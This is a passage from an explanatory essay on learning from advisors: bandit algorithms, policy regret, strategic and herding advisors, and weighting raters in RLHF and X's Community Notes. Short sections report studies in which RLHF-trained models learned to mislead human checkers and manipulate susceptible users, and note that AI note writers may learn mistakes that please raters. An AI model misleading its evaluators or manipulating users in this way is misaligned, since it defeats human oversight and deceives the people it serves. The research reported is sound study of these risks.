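2. The AI takes the weighted average of these probabilities, then mixes in a share γ of purely random choice. Every action therefore has a probability of at least γ/K.
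3. The AI draws an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1.
4. It divides the reward by the probability of the action it took. Each advisor's credit is this figure times the probability that the advisor gave to the action, and the AI multiplies the advisor's weight by exp(γ × credit/K).

In the flood barrier example, A recommends closing the barrier, B recommends leaving it open, and a dry night gives a reward of 1. If A has 90% of the weight and γ is 0.1, the barrier closes with probability 0.86. A gets a credit of 1/0.86 ≈ 1.16 for a dry night with the barrier closed, and B gets 1/0.14 ≈ 7.1 for a dry night with it open. Inverse probability weighting makes each advisor's average credit match the true chance of a dry night under its advice, which is 0.9 with the barrier closed and 0.2 with it open, however seldom the AI acts on B's advice.

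Auer and colleagues prove that EXP4's expected total reward falls short of the best advisor's by at most

(e − 1)γT + K·ln(N)/γ

over T rounds with N advisors, one of whom must be a dummy who recommends every action equally. The first term is mainly the price of exploring, and the second is the price of learning slowly. With two actions, 1,000 advisors and 10,000 decisions, the best γ is about 0.028 and the shortfall is at most 975. With ten advisors it is at most 563.

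The number of advisors matters little because each action tests every advisor who recommended it. If the AI instead treated the 1,000 advisors as separate slot machines and graded only the one it picked, its bound would exceed 10,000 and guarantee nothing. Bandit feedback still weakens the guarantee. Over 1,000 days with 1,000 advisors, EXP4's bound is about 308, compared with about 64 in the bound by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues for an algorithm that can grade every advisor daily.

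### The best advisor in a world that reacts

EXP4's guarantee is relative to the "best advisor", meaning the one whose recommendations would have earned the most if each round's rewards had stayed as they were. When Auer and colleagues apply their results to repeated games, they define regret as what a player lost by not using another strategy, with all the other players' choices held fixed, even though those players would often have chosen differently in response.

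de Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, contrast a driver with an airline. One driver's choice of route hardly affects tomorrow's traffic, but one airline's prices can change what its rivals charge. An environment of the second kind is reactive. If an advisor tells the airline to undercut its rivals, this may look right every day at that day's prices, even though it is the reason that everyone's prices keep falling.

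Their earlier paper, *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more in that round, whatever the other player does. The AI has one advisor who always says "cooperate" and one who always says "defect". Its opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the AI's previous move.

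| Advisor the AI follows for 100 rounds | AI's total reward | Regret with the opponent's moves held fixed | Regret with the opponent reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| "Defect" | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 |

If an AI cooperates, its opponent cooperates 100 times, and the AI calculates from those moves that defecting would have earned 100. If the AI defects, its opponent defects 99 times, and the AI calculates that cooperating would have earned almost nothing. An algorithm that minimizes ordinary regret therefore learns to defect. It earns about a third of what it could have, even though its record appears to support that choice.

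De Farias and Megiddo's remedy is an algorithm that follows one advisor for a stretch of rounds before grading them. In the i-th stretch, it picks an advisor at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the best average. An advisor's average includes only what the AI earned while following that advisor. Each time the algorithm picks an advisor again, it follows them for one round longer than it did the last time.

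The stretches need to be long enough for the score to reflect the opponent's reaction. If the AI switches from cooperating to defecting for n rounds, it earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round, an average of 0.2 + 0.8/n. If it switches back to cooperating for n rounds, it earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round, an average of 0.6 − 0.6/n. "Defect" still scores higher over three rounds, by 0.47 to 0.40, but "cooperate" scores higher over four, by 0.45 to 0.40.

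No algorithm can do this well against every opponent. De Farias and Megiddo imagine an opponent in a guessing game who plays at random for the first several rounds, then becomes easy to beat only if the player's opening moves matched a secret sequence. One advisor may happen to recommend that sequence, but the player has no way to identify this advisor in time. The player gets only one attempt, and with 20 opening moves, a random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

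They therefore assume that the opponent is flexible: over a long enough stretch, an advisor's average reward approaches the same value whatever happened before. Tit-for-tat meets this condition with these two advisors because it responds only to the previous round, but an opponent who never forgives a defection does not meet it. Against a flexible opponent, the algorithm eventually earns as much per round as the best advisor would have earned alone.

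"Eventually" can be a long time. If the AI explores with probability 1/i in stretch i, it makes only seven or eight random picks in 1,000 stretches. According to the follow-up paper, the number of stretches needed can then grow exponentially with the precision required. Exploring with probability 1/√i gives about 62 random picks and reduces this to polynomial growth. Exploring at a constant rate lets the AI notice when the world changes, but the AI then keeps running tests it may not need.

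### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave the comparison in the table's last column its name and a general definition. Let f_t be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far, and let X_1, …, X_T be the AI's actions. Policy regret is

Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The second sum is what the AI would have lost if it had taken action y from the start and the world had reacted to that. Ordinary regret uses f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y) instead, which describes an impossible situation in which the AI takes y every round but the world reacts to the actions it actually took. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can even lower its ordinary regret by provoking a reaction that makes every action equally bad, because it then does no worse than any alternative.

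No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if the world has unlimited memory. An adversary who knows the algorithm picks an action that the AI will take first with some probability p. If the AI takes that action first, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it loses nothing in those rounds. Expected policy regret over T rounds is then about pT. With ten actions, the adversary can always find one with p of at least 0.1, so the AI's expected loss is at least about a tenth of the maximum. Ordinary regret is zero, because the AI's choices make no difference from the second round on.

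If the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m, Arora and colleagues show that any ordinary bandit algorithm can be adapted. The AI repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and gives the algorithm only the batch's average loss. The algorithm now makes T/τ choices. Its ordinary regret grows with the square root of that number, and each choice counts τ times, so this contributes regret of order τ·√(T/τ) = √(Tτ). Earlier actions may also affect the loss for up to m rounds of each batch, which adds at most mT/τ. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. The two terms balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), and total policy regret is then of order T^(2/3) instead of the usual T^(1/2).

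The difference in exponents greatly affects how many decisions an AI needs. Ignoring constants, bringing average regret down to 0.01 takes 10,000 decisions at the faster rate and a million at the slower one. At one decision a day, a million decisions would take more than 2,700 years.

If the AI knows m, it can leave the first m rounds of each batch out of the grade. Against tit-for-tat, m is 1, and batches of two rounds are enough to give "cooperate" its true value of 0.6 and "defect" its true value of 0.2.

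Dekel and colleagues proved that in general no algorithm with bandit feedback can beat T^(2/3), even if the only effect of the AI's past actions is an added loss each time it switches. In their construction, all the losses drift up and down together, and one action is always better by a small, fixed amount. An AI that stays with one action can't tell whether a good week reflects the action or the drift. It has to switch back and forth to find out, and each switch adds to its loss. With full feedback, switching losses alone don't force this slower rate. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that other adversaries with short memories can force it even then, if losses may drift without a fixed limit.

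### Which worlds allow faster learning

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an AI may be unable to keep both kinds of regret low. Against tit-for-tat, low ordinary regret requires almost always defecting, while low policy regret requires almost always cooperating. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that this conflict disappears if both players use stable learning algorithms, whose choices barely depend on the last few moves. Many standard algorithms are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because it depends entirely on the last move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) objects that assuming stability rules out much of what makes opponents adaptive.

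Liu and colleagues compare the AI with strategies that can react, such as tit-for-tat, and not only with fixed actions. Two tit-for-tat players, who earn 0.6 each, have low regret by this measure. The paper proves that a guarantee is possible only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents remember the past perfectly. A strict limit on memory is not enough, because even a player who sees only the last round can record information about earlier rounds in its own moves. The paper instead assumes that the influence of past events fades exponentially. Its more practical algorithms still have to track every possible recent history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

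Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, brings policy regret back to order T^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps one policy for a whole period, and each period can be twice as long as the last. It discards each period's first m − 1 episodes, while the opponent adjusts, and ends the period early if the data contradict the model that justified the policy. The T^(2/3) limit doesn't apply because the opponent follows a fixed rule that responds smoothly to the AI's policy, unlike the drifting losses in Dekel and colleagues' proof. The AI also starts with a set of models that includes the true one.

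*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the world's reactions to about √T over T rounds. This limit might suit an AI whose choices barely affect a large market. It excludes the first-move trap, where a single choice changes the loss in every later round.

Given these results, a decision-maker should ask two questions before trusting a track record: how long the world takes to react to its choices, and whether the harm from a bad choice eventually fades. If voters or trading partners take a year to respond to a policy, grading an advisor on monthly results will reward advice like "defect".

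### Advisors who want tomorrow's weight

So far, the advisors have not acted in their own interest. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) assumes that each advisor reports whatever maximizes their expected weight in the next round. Its main example is the website FiveThirtyEight, which combined opinion polls and gave more weight to pollsters with better records. A pollster with a low rating could lose business.

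After each event, the algorithm multiplies an advisor's weight by a factor that depends on the report and the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty is the best strategy if and only if this factor is a proper score. One minus a fraction of the Brier penalty is a proper score. Bayes' rule instead uses the probability the advisor gave to what happened, which is not a proper score. Under Bayes' rule, an advisor who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a factor of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 by reporting that belief, but 0.7 by claiming certainty. Honesty would maximize the expected logarithm of this factor, which is a proper score, but advisors want to maximize the weight itself.

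When advisors exaggerate, the AI can't tell how sure they are. Suppose three equally weighted advisors believe the chances of an event are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. If they report honestly, the average is 0.43, so the AI should bet against the event. If they round their reports to 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.67, and the AI bets on it.

A proper factor removes the incentive to exaggerate, even for groups of advisors who want to increase their combined weight. But the decision-maker gets a weaker guarantee if it measures its own loss by absolute error. A randomized algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best advisor when advisors are honest, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm of the usual kind can guarantee this when they are selfish. Their best method guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times the best advisor's.

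Results look much better in ordinary cases than in the worst case. In simulations with ten advisors, the loss under proper factors was about 0.3% above the best advisor's after 200,000 rounds. The loss under the standard method, which used absolute error and led advisors to exaggerate their reports, was still 14% above the best advisor's.

Later papers question what advisors want. An advisor's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which depends partly on how well the others score. Suppose an advisor with a tiny share thinks an event has a 0.5 chance, while everyone else says 0.9. If the event doesn't happen, the others lose much of their weight, so a good score raises the advisor's share more. If each weight is multiplied by one minus half the Brier penalty, the advisor maximizes their expected share by reporting 0.37 instead of their true belief of 0.5.

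Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, solve this with wagering mechanisms, in which advisors in effect bet their weight against one another. These mechanisms achieve both honesty and vanishing regret, with full or bandit feedback, for advisors who look only one round ahead. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that a simple way to keep such advisors honest is to make each one's chance of selection a linear function of their loss, because an advisor then maximizes that chance by minimizing expected loss.

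Most real advisors look further ahead. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes how a standard algorithm keeps advisors nearly honest when they care about all future rounds. Over T rounds, no sensible report differs from the advisor's true belief by more than order 1/√T, which is about one percentage point for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) achieves exact honesty by assuming that an advisor's beliefs about different rounds are independent. In all these models the advisors' reports don't affect the events, so an advisor who can also steer the decision still has the incentives to lie that proper scores create.

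### Copying the first advisor

A decision-maker may also judge advisors less mechanically, by estimating how likely each one is to be skilled. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who care about such judgments may copy other managers and ignore their own information.

In a hypothetical example, half of all advisors are skilled, but nobody knows which ones. Skilled advisors all see the same clue, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Each unskilled advisor sees a separate clue that is no better than a coin toss. The first advisor says yes, but the second advisor's clue points to no. The two clues are equally strong, so the second advisor thinks both answers are equally likely.

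| Second advisor's answer | Grader's belief that the second advisor is skilled, if the answer is right | If it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (honest) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| "Yes" (copied) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Copying is safer because skilled advisors make the same mistakes. If both advisors are wrong, the grader thinks they may be skilled people who saw the same misleading clue, whereas an advisor who is wrong alone looks unskilled. In this example, the second advisor would need extra private evidence that made "no" about 88% likely before honesty became worthwhile. When the second advisor copies, the decision-maker gets only one advisor's information from two opinions. A grader who realizes the second advisor is copying will ignore the second "yes", but this doesn't make dissent any safer.

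Scharfstein and Stein claimed that this happens only if skilled advisors' clues are correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the paper's model produces herding even without correlation, except in degenerate cases. In the example, if skilled advisors' clues were independent, the second advisor would be indifferent between the two answers, but only because the evidence is perfectly balanced. Any public information that made "yes" slightly more likely would tip the second advisor toward copying.

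The same incentive can lead an advisor who speaks alone to withhold what they know. Suppose everyone thinks a recession has a 20% chance, and the advisor gets a clue that points to one and is right 65% of the time. The clue raises the chance to 32%, which is important news. But "no recession" is still more likely to be right, and a grader who takes reports at face value will think better of an advisor who says it. A grader who expects this learns nothing from the answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen later studied this problem under the name reputational cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, made by people who want to seem well informed.

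This advisor would have a reason to say 32% if the decision-maker asked for a probability and set weights by a published formula based on a proper score. The decision-maker must then stick to the formula rather than guess who is skilled. Herding is harder to prevent with a formula alone, but an AI can collect every report before showing any to other advisors.

Advisors may agree for reasons other than protecting their reputations. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) reviews several, including reasonably learning from what others have done. Advisors would still copy each other for that reason even if nobody scored them.

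### When the right advice looks suspect

In most economic models, reputation helps because people who want to be hired again work harder. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which the wish to look good destroys all the value of the relationship.

The model concerns a car mechanic. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers got but not which ones they needed. In this invented version, the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. If honest mechanics always do the right repair, hiring a mechanic is worthwhile as long as the chance that they are bad is at most two thirds.

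Suppose this chance starts at 30%. Each new engine raises it, first to 46%, then to 63%, then to 77%. A mechanic whose first three customers all need new engines therefore goes out of business, even if every repair was correct. After two engines, an honest mechanic who cares enough about future business will do a tune-up whatever the third car needs. Motorists can predict this. A mechanic who always does tune-ups is wrong half the time and not worth hiring, so nobody hires the mechanic once the chance reaches 63%.

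The same problem then arises at lower probabilities that the mechanic is dishonest. At 46%, one more engine replacement would raise the probability to 63%, and motorists would stop hiring the mechanic. An honest mechanic therefore avoids replacing engines at 46%, so nobody hires at that level either. The same reasoning applies at 30%. No motorist ever hires the mechanic, although there is a 70% chance that the mechanic is honest and would like to do every repair correctly.

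An engineer who tells a city it needs a new flood barrier is in a similar position if some engineers take commissions from manufacturers. An honest engineer may recommend a cheap repair to avoid looking corrupt. In the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) calls this pandering and lists Stephen Morris's 2001 work as another example. The crucial assumption is that nobody finds out whether the new barrier was needed. If the city could inspect the old barrier after removing it, a correct but expensive recommendation would improve the engineer's record.

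Deleting old records is a less promising solution. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* studies motorists who see only recent periods. If they see many periods, bad reputation survives because a suspicious repair leads motorists to stay away, and later motorists take the lack of customers as a reason to stay away too. If they see only a few, the harm disappears, but so does the benefit, because nobody learns enough to change their decision. The paper finds no intermediate memory length that avoids both problems.

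Each motorist in Ely and Välimäki's model cares about only one repair, so nobody will risk a bad one to learn about the mechanic for the sake of later customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if every party has long-run goals. An AI that will consult the same advisors thousands of times has such goals, so it can keep hiring an advisor who looks suspect for long enough to find out whether the expensive advice was right.

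## Raters whose ratings help settle the verdict

An AI that keeps consulting a suspect engineer can establish that the engineer is reliable only if someone eventually inspects the old flood barrier. Often there is nothing to inspect, as when people judge which of two chatbot answers is better or whether a correction to a social media post is helpful. The grader then has to derive the verdict from the ratings and grade each rater against a verdict that rater helped determine.

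### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published what is still the standard method for estimating reliability from agreement alone. Their data were several anesthetists' assessments of the same patients, with no record of the correct answers. The method has four steps:

1. Guess each correct answer, starting with the majority view.
2. Treat these guesses as true and calculate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
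3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

This works well if raters err independently, because careful raters then mostly agree with one another and careless ones disagree with everybody. It can fail badly if the majority shares a mistake.

Suppose five raters judge whether 20 chatbot answers are correct. Twelve answers are easy, and everyone judges them correctly. The other eight are fluent but false. Two expert raters reject these eight, while the other three raters accept them. The table uses the log-odds weights from the first section, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to each record.

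| | Each expert | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that are really correct | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Judgments that match the majority | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Weight after grading | 0.37 | 3.04 |

One of the three raters who accepted the false answers now outweighs both experts together. If that rater later learns to spot the mistake, the correct side will have three of the five raters but still lose the weighted vote, 6.1 to 3.8. Further rounds of estimation don't help. The ratings would also make sense if the three had been wrong together, but under a method that assumes independent mistakes, two unreliable raters are much more likely than three. Collecting more answers of the same kind only increases confidence in the estimates.

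### Weighting the people who train language models

AI developers have largely avoided this problem by giving raters equal weight. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe simple averaging as current practice. Agreement can still determine who gets to rate. OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how well their judgments matched the researchers' own, according to its 2022 paper. Leading developers publish little about how they weight individual raters now.

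Weighting raters equally gives the most accurate one no extra influence and rewards exaggeration. If four raters give an answer 5 out of 10 and the fifth wants the average to be 6, the fifth has to report 10. The median is a common remedy, but Hao and Duan show that it fails if raters want their own report to be the one chosen, because they then all converge on the same number, which need not be anyone's real opinion.

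Hao and Duan instead multiply each rater's weight each round by one minus a fraction of that rater's average squared error. They measure errors against what customers prefer when using the trained model. With five raters and 100 weekly rounds, the recommended fraction is about 0.12. A rater with an average squared error of 0.1 would then end up with about 12 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3. Hao and Duan prove that raters maximize their expected total weight by being honest, and that the system's average loss approaches that of the best rater.

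The proof assumes that raters expect customers to share their preferences. A rater who knows their taste is unusual would do better to predict the customers' taste than to report their own. The simulations used randomly generated raters and preferences instead of real people. A later paper, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025), proves that when raters want to steer the model toward their own preferences, any training method that makes honesty their best strategy can, in the worst case, produce a model that serves the group k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters.

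Customers' choices are a more independent standard than the raters' own consensus, but the model can influence customers too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then asked people to check the answers under time pressure. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming. Williams and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Weighting raters by agreement would make a rater who saw through such a model look unreliable.

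### How Community Notes finds agreement across camps

The largest public test of agreement-based standing is Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. These ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the formula that predicts each rating:

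rating = μ + h + i + f · g.

Here μ is a constant, h is the rater's general generosity and i is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's is g, so their product is large when the two match. An algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. X shows a note publicly if i is at least 0.4 and labels it Not Helpful if i is below −0.05. Most notes fall in between and get the label Needs More Ratings.

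For example, suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous and their viewpoints are either 1 or −1. Every rater with viewpoint 1 finds a note helpful, and nobody with viewpoint −1 does. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit is i = 0.3 and g = 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. X doesn't show the note even if 90% of its raters have viewpoint 1, which would give it an average rating of 0.9. A note that 70% of each group finds helpful averages only 0.7, but X shows it because its i is 0.5.

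The larger camp therefore can't settle a verdict by numbers alone. But the program has no outside way to check whether a verdict is right, and it uses these verdicts to grade the raters who produced them.

### Earning and losing standing

Twitter announced in 2022 that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes once they reached five. The score rises when a contributor's ratings match the eventual verdicts. It falls when they are the opposite, according to a rule that Social Media Today quotes. Contributors lose the ability to write if at least three of their last five notes end up Not Helpful.

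A second score determines whose ratings count. As Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* explains, the algorithm first scores all the notes, then scores them again using only raters with a good record. A rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of their ratings eligible for grading and s is the number of those that matched the verdict. In this formula, h is the number of notes they called helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. The score must be at least 0.66. A contributor who matched 22 of 30 verdicts gets 0.73 and passes, but endorsing a single abusive note would lower this to 0.40. Contributors who also write notes need at least five Helpful notes for each Not Helpful one.

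The program grades only ratings made before the note first received a verdict, so that people can't copy it. The rating must also come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all the ratings after that. Contributors can still guess what the verdict will be. The program also counts each contributor's rating toward the verdict that later grades it.

### Evidence that contributors conform

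Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after Rating Impact began in September 2022. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in it moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

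Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each contributor reports a mixture of their own view and the verdict they expect. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.9 and gives their own view 60% weight will report 0.48. The consensus then looks broader than it is, which gives the next contributor more reason to conform. This resembles herding to protect one's reputation, except that the pressure comes from a published formula.

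The timing weakens the evidence. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so both the rules and the people using the site were changing. Alimohammadi and colleagues call some of their comparisons descriptive. Established contributors shifted more than newcomers, which supports the paper's explanation but doesn't rule out others.

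One proposed algorithm weights raters by consistency instead of agreement. It first predicts each rating from a formula, then gives more weight to raters whose actual ratings stay close to the predictions, so a dissenter who applies the same standards every time keeps their influence. On data from 2023 and 2024, the algorithm reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6% and the median error by 28%.

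However, a consistent rater may be useless. Someone who rejects every note or always votes with their party is easy to predict. Also, the test measured how well the algorithm predicted ratings, not whether the notes it favored were true.

### When bad raters become the standard

The cut-off for raters is meant to exclude people who sabotage the program. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this cut-off by running X's published code on simulated ratings, so that they knew which notes were really helpful. Some of the simulated raters deliberately rejected notes they thought were helpful.

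The filter removed most of these saboteurs while they were fairly rare. But once they made up about 12% of raters, they shifted the consensus enough to look reliable, and the filter stopped catching them. Every helpful note then stayed hidden, and every published note was unhelpful. The saboteurs didn't need to coordinate to do this. Those who targeted only one political side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. When the honest raters were also biased, as few as 5% could suppress most of them. Notes from the other side were almost unaffected.

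These thresholds come from simulated raters with a single political dimension, so they are not forecasts for X. But as in the five-rater example, a filter based on agreement works only while the raters it should remove have little influence on the verdict.

X has added at least one protection for informative dissent, which gives unexpected objections more weight than predictable ones. According to *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a note needs a higher score if "Incorrect" ratings are surprisingly popular among raters the model had not predicted would give them.

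It is seldom clear from real ratings why people disagree. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that raters with different viewpoints split over notes already on display, which lowers the consensus on notes that would otherwise seem more helpful. It suggests that the split may reflect either legitimate scrutiny from the other side or coordinated or ideological voting. These two explanations would call for opposite changes to the raters' weights.

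### Notes written to please the raters

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must first pass a test on 50 notes. One check uses a model to predict how people would rate them.

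After that, its track record determines how many notes it may submit. Its hit rate is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by the number of its recent notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

X's own program, the Community Writer, is the most successful. One of its models learned from data on which notes people had found helpful. Others discard drafts that raters would probably reject, and one deletes submitted notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful, though its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. By September, its six accounts were writing 55% of Helpful notes, as DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing*. Across all human and AI writers, the daily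 number of Helpful notes rose by 86% in about a year.

The benefits are substantial, because a fast correction reaches more readers. But the program predicts the raters' verdict well, and that verdict is only a substitute for the truth. If raters tend to accept some kind of plausible mistake, a writer trained on their verdicts can learn to make it. The raters who object will then match fewer verdicts and may lose their influence. Miller and colleagues measure speed, coverage and success with raters, but not factual accuracy. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined.

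Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some people may also have stopped trying to compete with a program that can draft hundreds of thousands of notes a month. DiResta points out that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. But Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer faces the same quotas and uses the same public interface as other AI writers.

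DiResta also reports that 88% of all notes remain at Needs More Ratings, so contributors earn standing from only about one note in eight. Because these are the notes on which people with different views agreed, someone who is especially good at judging divisive claims has few chances to show it.

### Grading raters against other people

The simplest defense is to leave a rater's own vote out of the verdict used to grade them. If five raters vote by tossing coins, each will match the majority of the five 69% of the time, because their own vote counts toward it. Each will match the majority of the other four only half the time, if ties are split evenly.

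This stops rewarding raters for agreeing with themselves, but it still rewards them for sharing a popular mistake. In the example with two experts, the other three raters now each face a tie on the eight hard answers, so each of their scores falls from 20 out of 20 to 16, while the experts still get 12.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter (2007) restricts how much damage a newcomer can do. They designed it for systems that predict whether a person will like something. Each rater in turn may move the current prediction toward their own, but only by a fraction equal to their reputation, up to a maximum of 1. When the person finally gives their opinion, the rater's reputation changes by

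reputation × (penalty of the previous prediction − penalty of the rater's own prediction).

Suppose new raters start with a reputation of 0.01, and the system predicts a 0.5 chance that someone will like a film. A fake account submits a rating of 1, which moves the prediction to 0.505. If the person dislikes the film, the Brier penalty rises by only 0.005, and the account loses three quarters of its reputation. An account can never add more to the total penalty than its starting reputation, so 1,000 fake accounts can add at most 10 points, however many films they rate.

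Because of this protection, the system initially ignores most of what honest newcomers know. If the prediction is 0.5 each time, a rater who is always certain and right gains 25% in reputation per rating and needs 21 ratings to reach full influence. Starting everyone at 0.0001 would make attacks a hundred times weaker but double the number of ratings needed.

The limiter depends on an honest opinion from the person who receives the prediction. If the system used a consensus of raters instead, fake accounts could build their reputations by agreeing with one another.

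### Peer prediction and reciprocal scoring

Grading raters by simple agreement with another rater penalizes those who honestly report a minority view. Suppose 80% of notes are helpful, and each rater independently judges a note correctly 75% of the time. A rater who thinks a note is unhelpful should still expect another rater to call it helpful with probability 0.54, so the first rater is more likely to match by calling it helpful too.

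Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, removes this incentive. The grader turns each rating into a forecast of what another rater, the peer, will say, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "unhelpful" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "helpful" with probability 0.54, and "helpful" becomes a forecast of 0.71. The rater no longer has to match the peer and only needs to give the rating that lets the grader make the right forecast.

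| Report by someone who thinks the note is unhelpful | Chance of matching an honest peer | Expected Brier penalty as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Unhelpful" (honest) | 0.46 | 0.249 |
| "Helpful" (false) | 0.54 | 0.280 |

The grader needs to know how common helpful notes are and how accurate raters are, and the raters must share these beliefs. A bigger weakness is that honesty is only one equilibrium. If everyone says "helpful" about every note, each rater's penalty is 0.083, lower than the average of 0.22 when everyone is honest, and no rater would gain by being the first to stop. Later versions of peer prediction address this by comparing answers across many questions.

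Ezra Karger and colleagues adapted the idea to forecasts in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They ask forecasters to predict the median forecast of another skilled group, and score them on how close they come. They used this method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can resolve such questions, because a country can't go through the same months of a pandemic under every policy.

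If forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and honest, their own best estimate is usually a good guess at what that group will say. Scoring them against the group's median requires less knowledge from the grader than peer prediction does, but it fails when a forecaster has unusual information. A forecaster who thinks a policy would save 10,000 lives, but expects the other group's median to be 40,000, gets the best score by saying 40,000. The method therefore collects what skilled people commonly believe, and a forecaster who has noticed an error in that belief has no reason to reveal it.

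### Keeping advice out of its own answer key

These methods are all meant to stop advisors from choosing the answer used to grade them. Della Penna's externalized labels apply the same principle to advice that also affects a decision.

Suppose a company asks for proposals to move its software to a new system. It could have one language model read the proposals, pick a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. But a persuasive proposal could then sway the final judgment as well as the choice. Della Penna would have the company extract the claims and forecasts from every proposal into an official record and use the whole record to choose a provider. The company would then grade the provider with hidden tests, later audits or other people's reports. Giving the same model separate prompts for choosing and grading is not enough if the grader still sees the provider's own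 account of its work.

When the separation is imperfect, the advisor can still have some influence on the verdict. Della Penna's condition for honest advice accounts for this with the term 2Lε, where L is the most that the verdict can change the payment. ε is the largest gap between the probability of any verdict under the actual grader and under a clean one that the advisor can't influence, so it includes the grader's own bias as well as the advisor's influence. Della Penna proves that no bound smaller than 2Lε holds in general.

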